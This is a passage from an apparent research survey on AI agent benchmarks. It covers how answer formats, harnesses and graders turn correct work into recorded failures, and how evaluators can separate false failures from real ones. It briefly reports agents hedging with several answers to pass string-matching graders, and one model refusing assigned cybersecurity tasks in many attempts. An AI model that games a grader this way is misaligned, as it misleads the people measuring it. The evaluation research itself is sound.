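Zhang and colleagues used a script to search for unrealised actions, in which the model chose its next action but the harness received no instruction to carry it out. They found them in 27 runs in Codex CLI, 162 in Pi CLI, and none in the other two harnesses. In all of the Pi CLI cases and all but one of the Codex CLI cases, they found no later response linked to the intended action.

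This cannot be the main cause of the low scores. Within each of the two harnesses, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones. In Codex CLI, the 373 unaffected runs did almost as badly as the 27 affected ones, so something else must account for most of the 58-point gap between Codex CLI and OpenCode.

The token counts suggest Kimi did very little work in Codex CLI and Pi CLI. It used about 57 times as many tokens in OpenCode as in Pi CLI, and about 19 times as many as in Codex CLI. Its scores in Codex CLI and Pi CLI also hardly varied, with the best of four attempts at each task averaging about 12, almost the same as the average attempt. In OpenCode, the best attempts were 11 points higher than the average. An agent may score about 12 on ClawMark even if it leaves most of the work undone.

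MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between 52 and 63 in both harnesses, so neither harness is generally unsuitable for the benchmark. Kimi does not always fail in Pi CLI either, since it scored 95.9 there on AgentSkillOS. The problem seems specific to Kimi on this benchmark, and lack of ability is an unlikely cause, given its score in OpenCode.

Premature endings could still be a cause, because the script counted only replies with no visible text. A reply such as "I'll check the inbox now" without a tool call would not appear in the table. If the harness treated such a reply as the end of the day's work, the run would still end normally and count as valid. Rerunning Kimi in Codex CLI and Pi CLI, with a reminder like Inspect's after each reply without a tool call, would test this explanation.

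## How a required answer syntax turns right answers into wrong ones

A correct answer that reaches the grader can still fail because of how the model wrote it. SWE-bench mostly avoids this problem because its grader runs code. Many other benchmarks ask for a number or a name and compare it with a stored answer, so they need rules about units, decimals, separators or JSON keys. The prompt states some of these rules, but others are only in the grader's code.

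### GAIA's answer template

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants on 466 questions, many of which require searching the web or reading an attached file. Its system prompt tells the model to end with "FINAL ANSWER:" and then a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers must have no commas or units, such as a dollar or percent sign, and text must have no articles or abbreviations. These rules apply "unless specified otherwise", so a question can override them.

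Mialon and colleagues call the scoring rule a quasi-exact match. The scorer normalises the model's answer according to the type of the stored answer, then compares the two. In the copy of the scorer that OpenJarvis publishes, if the stored answer is a number, the model's number must equal it exactly. If the stored answer contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer splits both answers into lists and rejects the model's answer when the lists differ in length. Normalisation removes some formatting differences, so "$1,000" matches a stored answer of 1000 in test cases from Hazy Research, a Stanford group.

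These rules can conflict. One of GAIA's sample questions asks which astronaut in a certain group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The answer should be a last name, a semicolon and the number, with commas as thousands separators, but the stored answer printed in the paper is "White; 5876", with no comma. The table applies the scorer's rules to three ways of writing the same correct result.

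| Answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `White; 5876` | Pass | It matches the stored answer |
| `White: 5876` | Fail | A colon doesn't separate items, so the list has one item instead of two |
| `White; 5,876` | Fail | The comma splits the number, so the list has three items |

The second answer breaks a rule stated in the question. The third follows every instruction, because the template bans commas in numbers unless the question asks for them. A model that ignored that request and followed the template's default would pass. These grades assume that the scorer splits text at both commas and semicolons, as its check for both characters suggests.

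Mialon and colleagues write that models at GPT-4's level follow the format easily. A June 2026 entry on GAIA's leaderboard scored 93.36%, so the format can have lowered that system's score by at most 6.64 points. Weaker models may lose more points, but no audit seems to have regraded the same GAIA answers under a looser rule.

Several groups have changed the scoring rule instead. *DAGent* (2026) replaced answer matching with a language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent, and *ToolAnchor* (2026) also uses a model to judge answers. Two papers could therefore report different GAIA scores for identical answers.

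### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks it to rerun the computation and report particular results in a JSON file. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the hardest level rose from 42% to 95% in about a week, although the model hadn't changed.

The Princeton team that runs the leaderboard first tested the model in its own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then sent the team results from a harness that used Claude Code and pointed out several grading errors. The team spent three days checking his results and published its account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, on 3 December 2025. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, which are more exact than those in the account.

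| Harness | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42.22% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 77.78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Manually corrected | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

Changing the harness added 16 passes, or 35.6 percentage points. Correcting the grades added another 17.7 points. Seven more passes accounted for 15.6 of those, and the other 2.1 came from removing a task that nobody could reproduce because its dataset had gone offline. The team says it graded eight affected tasks as correct, which would make 43 passes, one more than the score reflects. Presumably one of the eight, or the removed task, had already counted as a pass.

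Only the Claude Code run has a manually corrected score. Regrading CORE-Agent's 26 failures could have widened or narrowed the gap between the harnesses.

The gain from the harness probably had little to do with answer syntax, and it varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The Princeton team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may limit stronger models.

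The grading errors came partly from the way the benchmark set its tolerance. *CORE-Bench* (2024) explains that its developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run's result should fall. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula for this interval is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 4.97s.

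If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so the method allows no rounding in numerical answers to the other 164.

In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic also mentions ambiguous task descriptions and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The Princeton account similarly cites small floating-point differences and vague tasks where a valid interpretation counted as wrong as causes, and notes that Opus 4.5 often used a correct method the graders hadn't expected. Neither account gives the number of tasks each cause affected, so the effect of the precision rule alone is unknown.

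About two-thirds of the rise from 42% to 95% came from the less constrained harness. Anthropic's guide presents the rise as a single jump after bug fixes and the harness change, and it describes the grading faults in detail but mentions the harness only briefly. A reader could easily conclude that bad grading caused most of the original failures.

The follow-up paper, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026), corrected 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of three tasks. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. Because the tasks and some model settings had also changed, better grading can't be the whole reason the gap shrank.

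Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failures from four harnesses by cause. Two came from precision or rounding and one from a format mismatch, while 18 came from a wrong metric or another calculation error. On the repaired benchmark, strong agents rarely lost credit over the form of their answers.

### Regrading the same answers

Regrading isolates the effect of an answer rule because the answers stay the same and only the grader changes, whereas changing the harness also alters what the model does. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) regraded answers to 96 tax questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. This wasn't an agent test, since the models had no tools, but an agent benchmark's grader could also mark right answers wrong because of their syntax.

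The prompt asks the model to state the tax amount first. The scorer then deletes every full stop before it reads the number, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. The stored answer is 259,487. For a model's number p and a stored answer r, the scorer accepts the answer if

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1.

This allows an error of about 10%, but deleting the decimal point makes the number 100 times too large. When Xiao and Cai kept the decimal point, each of three models had between 83 and 87 answers accepted, up from 8 or 9.

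The formula has another fault: when the stored answer is zero, it accepts only numbers between 0.09 and 0.11, so a correct answer of 0 fails and a wrong answer of 0.10 passes. Fixing this added four accepted answers per model, bringing the final totals to between 87 and 91. The corrections also changed the ranking, moving GPT6 Luna from first place to last.

Some of the newly accepted answers may still be wrong. For the $259,487 case, the formula accepts anything from about $233,500 to $285,400, so a model could get the tax wrong by $25,000 and still pass. The original benchmark had this very loose tolerance and also a parser that rejected nearly every correct answer.

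The best evidence for agents comes from *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, an agent loads raw data into a warehouse and builds tables from it. A table passes only if every column matches the stored version, so one difference in format can make a whole table fail. Zanoli and colleagues concluded that 156 (23.6%) of the 660 mismatched columns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's output were correct.

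One column had the description "The GNP growth rate of the country." The agent wrote 0.0441 for Aruba, while the stored answer was 4.41. All 178 values in the column differed by a factor of 100, so the agent had done the calculation correctly but guessed the wrong unit. Other rejected columns used true and false instead of 1 and 0, or had their rows in a different order. Some of the 156 mismatches came from duplicate rows in the stored data, so the agent couldn't have avoided them by changing its format.

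A more tolerant grading script raised the number of passing tables from 46 to 61 out of 203 (22.66% to 30.05%). Three engineers then compared a sample of columns without seeing either script's results. The majority verdict matched the new script's result on all 20 sampled columns that had changed from fail to pass. Of 15 columns that both scripts had rejected, they judged 7 equivalent, so the new script may still be too strict.

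In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the runs that GPT 5.5 failed on a set of 165 website tasks. The reviewers changed 9 to 14 failures to passes in each of four settings, which raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. They could accept an equivalent format, harmless extra text, or a different order if the task didn't specify an order. They could not accept a half-completed form, an answer without evidence from the page, or the model's own claim that it had finished.

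Other recovered runs made changes to a website that the automatic check missed, or ended with an invalid stop command, so strict answer syntax explains only part of the gain. Reviewers looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise the score, and any wrong answers that the original check accepted still count as passes.

### Typed answers and numerical tolerance

Benchmark designers have good reasons to require an exact form. A program can compare two strings with little computation and get the same result every time. A clear form can also prevent false failures. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) scored one model on the same civics questions in two ways. The model got 20.8% when a program searched its free text for an option letter, and 93.9% when the prompt required the letter in a box at the end. In one case, the free-text search picked out "W", which wasn't an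 option.

Automatic grading needs an unambiguous answer, but the prompt can specify its form. *AusClinBench*, a test of Australian clinical policy, rejected "the entire limb" because the stored answer was `entire_limb`. It also rejected a correct answer of "2-6" because the model used a longer dash in place of the hyphen. *AusClinBench* (2026) reports fixing these errors by listing the allowed options in the prompt and response schema and rerunning the models on those questions. The grader still uses exact matching.

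A typed answer field does the same for numbers, dates and lists. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes a revised WebArena benchmark that no longer uses a language model as judge. In one task, the agent must find the number of successful orders in each month from May to December 2022. The instructions now specify a list of objects, each with a `month` and a `count` field, and a program compares the values according to their type. *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives for one baseline agent, though the new version also corrected unclear instructions and faulty checks.

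A typed field is still a syntax rule that models can break. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on Cho's JSON tasks when the prompt also listed process steps. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble writing valid JSON, which may be true when nothing else in the prompt encourages them to write prose.

Some tasks don't fit a typed field unless the designer changes the question. ServiceNow replaced a request for the main criticisms of a product with a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can grade the new task exactly, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can recognise a criticism.

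The tolerance for a numeric answer should match the precision the task requires. If the task calls for two decimals, the grader can accept any answer within 0.005 of the stored value. With a stored value of 96.124991, it would accept 96.12 and reject 96.13. A 10% tolerance like LegalBench's would accept anything from about 86.5 to 105.7, including impossible values above 100 if the number were an accuracy in percent. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, requires numbers to match exactly unless the task states a tolerance. A grader can fairly treat 0.0441 and 4.41 as equal if the task doesn't specify a unit, but if the task calls for a percentage, being off by a factor of 100 is a real error.

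Looser text matching can let wrong answers through. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), 176 WebArena tasks only check that the answer contains a certain string, while 45 require an exact match. A search for "10" also finds it inside "100", so *TimeWarp* matches only whole words. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) found that some agents in cybersecurity tasks gave several answers, only one of which was right. Even a whole-word search for the correct string would reward that kind of guessing.

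The string can also be correct while the rest of the answer is wrong. In one task from the benchmark TheAgentCompany, the agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusions about the budget, and the grader gave the replies full credit.

A language model can judge paraphrases that no fixed rule anticipates. *ExCyTIn-Bench* checked 163 of its judge's verdicts by hand and found no errors, partly because each answer was a short string. Anthropic recommends using fixed rules where possible and model judges where necessary. For GAIA, Hazy Research tries an exact match first and uses a model as a fallback. This saves money, but a model that sees only the answers the exact match rejected can correct false failures, not false passes.

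## How to tell a false failure from a real one

The log of a failed run seldom settles what caused the failure. Evaluators have four ways to check, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Label the transcript | Which runs contain a protocol error | Whether the error cost the credit |
| Regrade the same output | Whether the handoff or the grader lost correct work | What the model would have done under another rule |
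| Repair the broken step and resume | Whether that one error cost the credit | What the rule did to the rest of the run |
| Rerun with only the rule changed | How many failures the rule causes on average | Which individual failures it caused |

The order reflects how much of a rule's effect each test covers. If only the grader might be at fault, regrading is enough and gives a more exact answer than a rerun.

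### Labelling transcripts

A person or a language model can label a transcript by reading the failed run and naming what went wrong. This takes little effort and can uncover problems that aren't visible in a score. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to do the work in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by entering the refusal in the tool for submitting answers. Three others made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their replies, although the harness was designed for one in every reply. But the Institute notes that it can't tell from its data which of these problems a different prompt or agent design would fix.

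*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that no label can separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. It cites an earlier study of multi-agent systems in which failures to verify the work were also frequent in successful runs. It therefore helps to label some passing runs too. If a third of the failed runs and a third of the passing runs contain a format error, the errors probably cause few of the failures. A higher rate among the failed runs still might not mean that format errors caused the failures, because hard tasks take more steps and every step is another chance to make a format error.

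Studies differ widely on how far a language model's labels can be trusted. They usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a person and a language model that labelled failures from the research literature and from GitHub. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had native speakers of eleven languages check a model's labels on 179 solutions to maths problems. They agreed with the model almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (0.932), but barely more than chance on whether the solver had noticed a key detail and then dropped it (0.093).

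The instructions caused most of that disagreement. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions that the people had received, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between the two groups of people. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that instructions also affected how a judge labeled failed agent runs. The judge's agreement with human labels for timeouts was 0.48 with a short definition, but fell to zero with a longer one that gave timeouts priority, because the judge then never chose that label.

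The order of the questions can matter as much as their wording. Half of the failures in Beesetty's study showed signs of more than one category, and the classifier kept the first one that matched. Depending on the order, the share of failures in the main category ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Similarly, if an agent run has both a malformed call and faulty reasoning, a table that gives each failure one label could count it as either a format failure or a reasoning failure, depending on which the judge checks first.

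Format errors should be relatively easy to find, because the harness's parser detects them and a script can count the rejections. But a judge labelling failed runs needs to see the rejection records. In an audit for *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models labelled 150 failed runs from transcripts that left out the harness's flags. The automatic labels put 45 of these runs in two categories that depend on those flags, including one for agents that got stuck after a rejection, but none of the three models ever chose either category.

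### Regrading the same output

Regrading scores the same work again under a corrected rule, as the Princeton team did on CORE-Bench. It doesn't rerun the model, so chance can't change the result. If the work now passes, the old rule caused the failure.

In the time-zone example, the fourth run lost `aliases.py` because `git diff` left it out of the patch. An evaluator can copy the file from the container, add it to the patch and run the tests. Regrading can't help with the first run, because the model obeyed the ban on editing `setup.cfg` and never wrote the missing line.

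Zhang and colleagues showed how much a handoff rule can matter by rescoring their own runs. They compared the official scores with scores that credited only valid completions, and the stricter rule lowered 35 of 72 results. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax M3's score with DeepAgents fell from 31.1 to 25.6, while its score with Codex CLI stayed at 30.6. This reversed the ranking of the two harnesses, even though the runs were the same.

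A more lenient grader can pass work that should fail, so evaluators should check what it newly accepts. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent retry bugs it had failed to fix and scored each retry with the tests for that bug. They then ran the projects' full test suites on the retries that had passed. Some had broken other behaviour. This was more common when the agent had seen the test results from its earlier attempt, so part of the apparent benefit of showing it those results disappeared.

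### Repairing one step and resuming

Many protocol errors happen mid-run, before there is any finished work to regrade. In the second run of the time-zone example, the parser rejected a reply because it had two code blocks. To test whether the rejection changed the result, an evaluator can restore the container and the conversation to the moment before it, run both blocks exactly as the model wrote them, and let the model continue. The evaluator should not improve the code, because the test would then also measure the evaluator's help.

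If the resumed run passes, the model might still have recovered without the repair. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, handle this with a placebo. They restore the same state again, replay the agent's original action and let the agent continue from there. With five continuations on each side, they calculate:

effect of the repair = pass rate after the repaired action − pass rate after the original action

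If four of five continuations pass after both blocks run, and one of five passes after the original rejection, the repair raises the pass rate by 60 percentage points.

A placebo matters even for failures that look consistent. Canale and Soulis began with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. As a placebo, they resumed each run partway through without any repair, and they excluded the 16 that passed more than 20% of the time.

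Resuming a failed run keeps the earlier steps the same, which is an advantage over starting again. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time, compared with 80.78% for replays that reused the recorded steps.

But a restored state can differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies had identical hashes, yet 9 of the 24 continued differently from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did at a 20% failure rate. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grades were the same, so checking only the grades would have missed the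 problem.

The model that failed also has to be the one that continues the task. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) chose repairs for a 7-billion-parameter model by testing how well a 14-billion-parameter model could continue from them. In a simulated household, these repairs raised the smaller model's success rate by 25 percentage points less than repairs chosen by testing the smaller model itself. A stronger substitute might similarly recover from a format rejection that would have stopped the original model, which would make the rule look harmless.

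The step to repair is normally hard to find. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened. Protocol errors are easier to locate if the harness logs each rejection. However, a repair removes only one error, and the model may break the same rule again later.

### Rerunning with only the rule changed

The most direct test is to change the rule and run the task again from the start. This captures every effect of the rule, including harm to a model that obeyed it. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) objects that complete reruns are expensive and hard to interpret, because later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. This is a serious problem for a single run, but the unrelated differences should roughly cancel out over many runs if evaluators also rerun the tasks with the rule in place.

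Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and fails 60. In 20 of the failed runs, the log shows that the model broke a particular protocol rule. An evaluator reruns those 20 tasks without the rule, and 9 pass. The evaluator also reruns them with nothing changed, and 2 pass. The table gives three estimates of how many failures the rule caused.

| Method | Failures blamed on the rule | Share of the 60 failures |
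|---|---|---|
| Count every failure with a visible error | 20 | 33% |
| Count the tasks that pass without the rule | 9 | 15% |
| Subtract the tasks that pass unchanged | 7 | 12% |

The last estimate is the best of the three, but it is still imprecise because it rests on 20 tasks. If we treat the two sets of reruns as independent samples, a rough 95% interval runs from 2 to 12 failures, or 3% to 20% of the 60. Repeating each rerun several times would narrow the interval. The estimate is also an average, so we can't tell which of the 9 tasks would have passed anyway.

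### Why the unchanged rerun is needed

Models sample their output, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It passed 77 of them every time, failed 28 every time, and had mixed results on the other 45. One failed run on a task with mixed results is not much evidence about the rule or the model.

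The share of failures that a plain retry fixes varies too much between studies to reuse a figure from one of them. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of 181 failures in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. Luan and colleagues found that restarting the whole task, even with feedback on the failed answer, fixed at most 6.9% of failures in three attempts. Their tasks were probably much harder for the agents, which had failed at least 536 of their 600 original runs. At the rate Ye and colleagues found, about 6 of the 20 tasks in the worked example would pass on a plain retry, so the rule would account for only 3 of the 9 passes.

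### Failures without a visible error

The estimate of 7 leaves out the 40 failures in which the log showed no broken rule. Some of those could also be false, because the model may have obeyed an instruction that hurt its performance, or the harness may have accepted an action and then carried out a different one, like the reversed scroll in the Gemini desktop harness. Suppose the evaluator reruns these 40 tasks too, and 4 pass with the rule removed while 1 passes with it in place. The rule then accounts for another 3 failures, which brings the total to 10 of 60, or 17%.

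Rerunning all the failures still leaves a bias, because the 40 tasks that passed aren't rerun and so have no chance to fail. Some passed by luck and would fail on a second attempt. Others may have passed because of the rule. Qwen3.5 2B, for example, failed every one of Cho's tasks until a longer prompt specified which files it could change. If removing a rule makes 7 failed tasks pass but 5 passing tasks fail, the benchmark score rises by only two points. A fair comparison runs all 100 tasks several times with the rule and several times without it.

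The same bias enters ordinary testing when evaluators decide which runs to repeat. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. They may underestimate it if they treat spurious failures as real, or if an easily fixed weakness never appears as a specific failure. As a safeguard, the script in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) repeated attempts that had stopped with a technical error or had never run, but never repeated one because the answer was wrong.

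### A formula for badly matched models and harnesses

Researchers often have scores for several models in several harnesses but no reruns with a single rule changed. A formula can then measure how far one pairing departs from what the averages predict. For model m and harness h, the interaction is:

score(m, h) − mean score of m − mean score of h + overall mean

For example, two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses that differ only in their edit format.

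| | Patches | Search-and-replace | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Mean | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Model A's average score and the average score with patches are both 40, which is 10 points below the overall mean of 50. If these two effects simply added up, model A would score 30 with patches. It scores 20, so the interaction is 20 − 40 − 40 + 50 = −10.

The −10 is easy to misread because the formula spreads Model A's 40-point loss with patches over the whole table. Model B with search-and-replace also gets −10 (60 − 60 − 60 + 50), although nothing went wrong there. With two models and two formats, all four interactions always have the same absolute value, so the formula can reveal a mismatch, but we need the scores to see where it is.

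The result also depends on which models are in the table. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that the interaction for GLM-5.3-Flash in the harness Goose fell from +4.62 to +1.92 points when one other model was left out. Averaging over benchmarks can also hide a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to valid completion rates and got −17.6 points for Kimi K2.7 with Codex CLI on SWE-bench-45 and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, but the average over all six benchmarks was +0.1.

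Repeated runs are also necessary, because a single unlucky score looks just like a mismatch between model and harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses three times each on medical tasks, which let them separate the model-harness interaction from variation between runs. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 pairings but counts only one run per task, and acknowledges that it can't measure variation between runs.

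None of these comparisons can identify a single rule as the cause. Starace found gaps of up to 28 percentage points between three harnesses running Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions. One harness had different tools from the other two, so even a large, well-measured gap doesn't show that a format rule was responsible.

### METR's study of GPT-4o

In 2024, METR tried to estimate how many of an agent's failures were easy to fix. Trained annotators read 152 failed runs by GPT-4o and picked out the most important mistake in each. METR then sorted the mistakes into the three categories from its guidelines, judging 78 (51%) spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 (4%) tradeoffs.

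Most of the mistakes had nothing to do with format, so this doesn't mean that half of the failures were false in the sense used here. The most common mistakes were bad reasoning (28%) and bad plans (16%), followed by stopping too early, bad code and misread output. These five types made up about 74% of the total. METR also found some protocol errors. In one run, a function call full of blank space ended the attempt. In others, the agent sent a shell command to the Python tool, but METR says such slips generally didn't affect the rest of the run.

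METR also chose 10 failed runs from five tasks and tried to correct them. In each, the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR went back to that point, sampled several new actions and continued with the first that didn't repeat the mistake. It did this again whenever the mistake returned. Four of the 10 runs then succeeded.

METR describes no control in which the agent resumed from the same points without this filtering, so some of the four successes might have come from resampling alone. Ye and colleagues fixed about 3 in 10 failures with plain retries. They used a different model and different tasks, but their result suggests that 4 out of 10 isn't clearly better than plain retrying. METR called this a small experiment. It is an early example of repairing a step and resuming, but we can learn almost nothing from it about format rules.

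### Whether following a format is itself a capability

Even a perfect rerun doesn't settle what to call the result. If a model finds the right fix but writes it in a form that the prompt clearly ruled out, some researchers count this as a real weakness. Zhang and colleagues use the term "harness-use capability" for how effectively a model can work with a given harness. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes malformed tool calls as tool-use failures and broken output rules as failures to follow instructions, and links both to the model's capabilities. On this view, removing the rule makes the test easier.

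METR takes the opposite view and counts simple formatting mistakes as spurious, meaning easily fixed. Yang and colleagues' results partly support this. When they adapted harnesses to small models, scores improved significantly in 16 of 21 model-task combinations. On a budget-approval task, Gemma 4 26B rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% that the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in the ordinary harness. But the new harness also gave Gemma a fixed plan, removed tools it didn't need and stopped it from sending the same message twice. The gain doesn't measure trouble with formats, because the harness was doing part of the task.

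Whether a format failure should count against a model depends largely on what claim the score is meant to support. If the claim is about how reliably the model works in a particular harness, following the format is part of the capability and every failure counts. A company that has to use that harness loses the fix whether the model got the code or the format wrong. But a false failure should not count in a claim about what the model could do elsewhere, because following that format isn't part of the capability being measured. Grok Code Fast 1's low score with patches in Bölük's test is the right one for someone who must use that patch tool, but it badly understates the model's ability to fix such bugs.

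Breaking a rule is evidence that a model is unreliable only if the model could have known and followed that rule. The agent that wrote Aruba's growth rate as 0.0441 had no instruction about the unit, so its rejected answer isn't evidence of how well it follows formats. A model that receives two contradictory instructions will break one of them however reliable it is. But if a model keeps breaking every reasonable format even after clear examples and error messages, that is a capability failure.

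## How often graded failures are protocol failures

The published share of failed runs with a format or delivery problem ranges from 1.8% to 62.8%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what was counted, and none of the figures is an estimate of false failures.

Some studies count every run with a format error, even if the model corrected it and passed. Others count only failures caused mainly by one. Neither count shows whether a failure was false, meaning that the work would have passed without the format error.

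The highest figure comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs from three of the benchmarks for errors. The lowest comes from *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026). Park works at Turing, which builds training and evaluation data for AI models and contributed tasks to that benchmark. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) classified failures on Agents' Last Exam, their benchmark of professional computer work. The table also includes *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, which covers hard tasks from 45 benchmarks, and *Harness-Bench*, which compares seven harnesses on office and engineering tasks.

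| Study | Models and harnesses | Runs labelled | What the labeller counted | Labeller | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, CORE-Bench | 2025 models; 36 pairings over three benchmarks | 1,634 over three benchmarks, passes included | Error present: wrong keys or data types in the results file | Language model, with a sample checked by hand | 62.8% (28.1% of passes) |
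| Kapoor and colleagues, SciCode | As above | As above | Error present: final cell isn't pure, valid Python | As above | 10.5% (0% of passes) |
| *Harness-Bench* | Ten models in seven harnesses | 4,200 without full credit, 1,400 with it | Error present: wrong tool, argument or target | GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 runs checked by two people | 11.8% (14.1% of full-credit runs) |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | About 130 failures, less timeouts | Main cause: output in the wrong format, location or structure | Codex, then GPT-4o | 10% |
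| Park | Ten pairings, six of them in Terminus-2 | 2,980 failures | Main cause: failed at delivery | Turing, from the grader's verdicts | 1.8% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its native harness and Terminus-2 | 6,028 failures | Up to three failure modes per run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tuned on human labels | No separate figure for format |

### Format errors in runs that passed

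Kapoor and colleagues used the labelling model to flag any CORE-Bench run whose JSON results file had a wrong key or data type. It flagged 62.8% of the failed runs, but also 28.1% of the successful ones. In each of those successful runs, either the grader accepted a faulty file or the labelling model flagged a correct one.

Failed runs had a flag about 35 percentage points more often, so some runs may have lost credit because of wrong keys or types. But a wrong type can also follow from a real failure. An agent that never gets the paper's code to run has no number to report and may write an explanation instead, in which case correcting the type wouldn't supply the number. Many agents may have had this problem, because dependency errors and similar obstacles affected 40.3% of the failed CORE-Bench runs.

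Nadgir and colleagues assigned causes to 56 CORE-Bench failures and traced only three (5%) to rounding or format. They studied newer models, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 62.8% reported for the same benchmark. Still, the gap is a reason not to read 62.8% as a share of causes.

Kapoor and colleagues write that agents often fail because their answer violates an explicit instruction. Their evidence comes partly from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, where the labeller flagged 67.0% of failures and 44.7% of successes. These flags were for final answers that the agent hadn't backed up with a search, not for format errors.

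SciCode asks for scientific code, and the labeller flagged a run if its final cell contained anything but valid Python. No successful run had this flag, as expected if such a cell can't run, so the error probably decided the grade in flagged runs. But the flag covers both explanatory text left in the cell, which breaks a protocol rule, and syntax errors, which are ordinary bugs. The code might also have been wrong without the explanatory text. If the labels are right, false failures from this rule therefore make up at most 10.5% of SciCode's failures.

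AssistantBench requires a blank answer when the agent can't find the information, but the harness used to run it requires the agent to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents followed the harness and explained what was missing, and the grader scored the explanation as an answer. Kapoor and colleagues say this lowered accuracy, but they give examples and don't report how often it happened.

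### Tool errors that models recover from

*Harness-Bench* labelled passing runs too, on a larger scale. Its main sample has 5,600 runs, with 20 that received full credit and 60 that did not for each pairing of model and harness. GPT-5.6 Luna checked excerpts from each run for six types of error. One type is calling an unsuitable tool, or calling a tool with a wrong argument or target.

Luna found such calls in 694 runs, 197 of which received full credit. The calls appeared in 14.1% of full-credit runs and 11.8% of the others, so these errors probably kept few runs from receiving full credit. Models recovered completely from all but 74 of the 729 errors that Luna recorded. Even if each of those 74 occurred in a different run without full credit, they would affect under 2% of those runs.

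The labels seem fairly reliable. Two people reviewed 100 runs without seeing Luna's labels, and each chose exactly the same labels as Luna for 97% or 98% of the runs. However, 1,467 of the 6,864 runs in the wider collection had too little evidence for any label, so Luna may have missed some errors.

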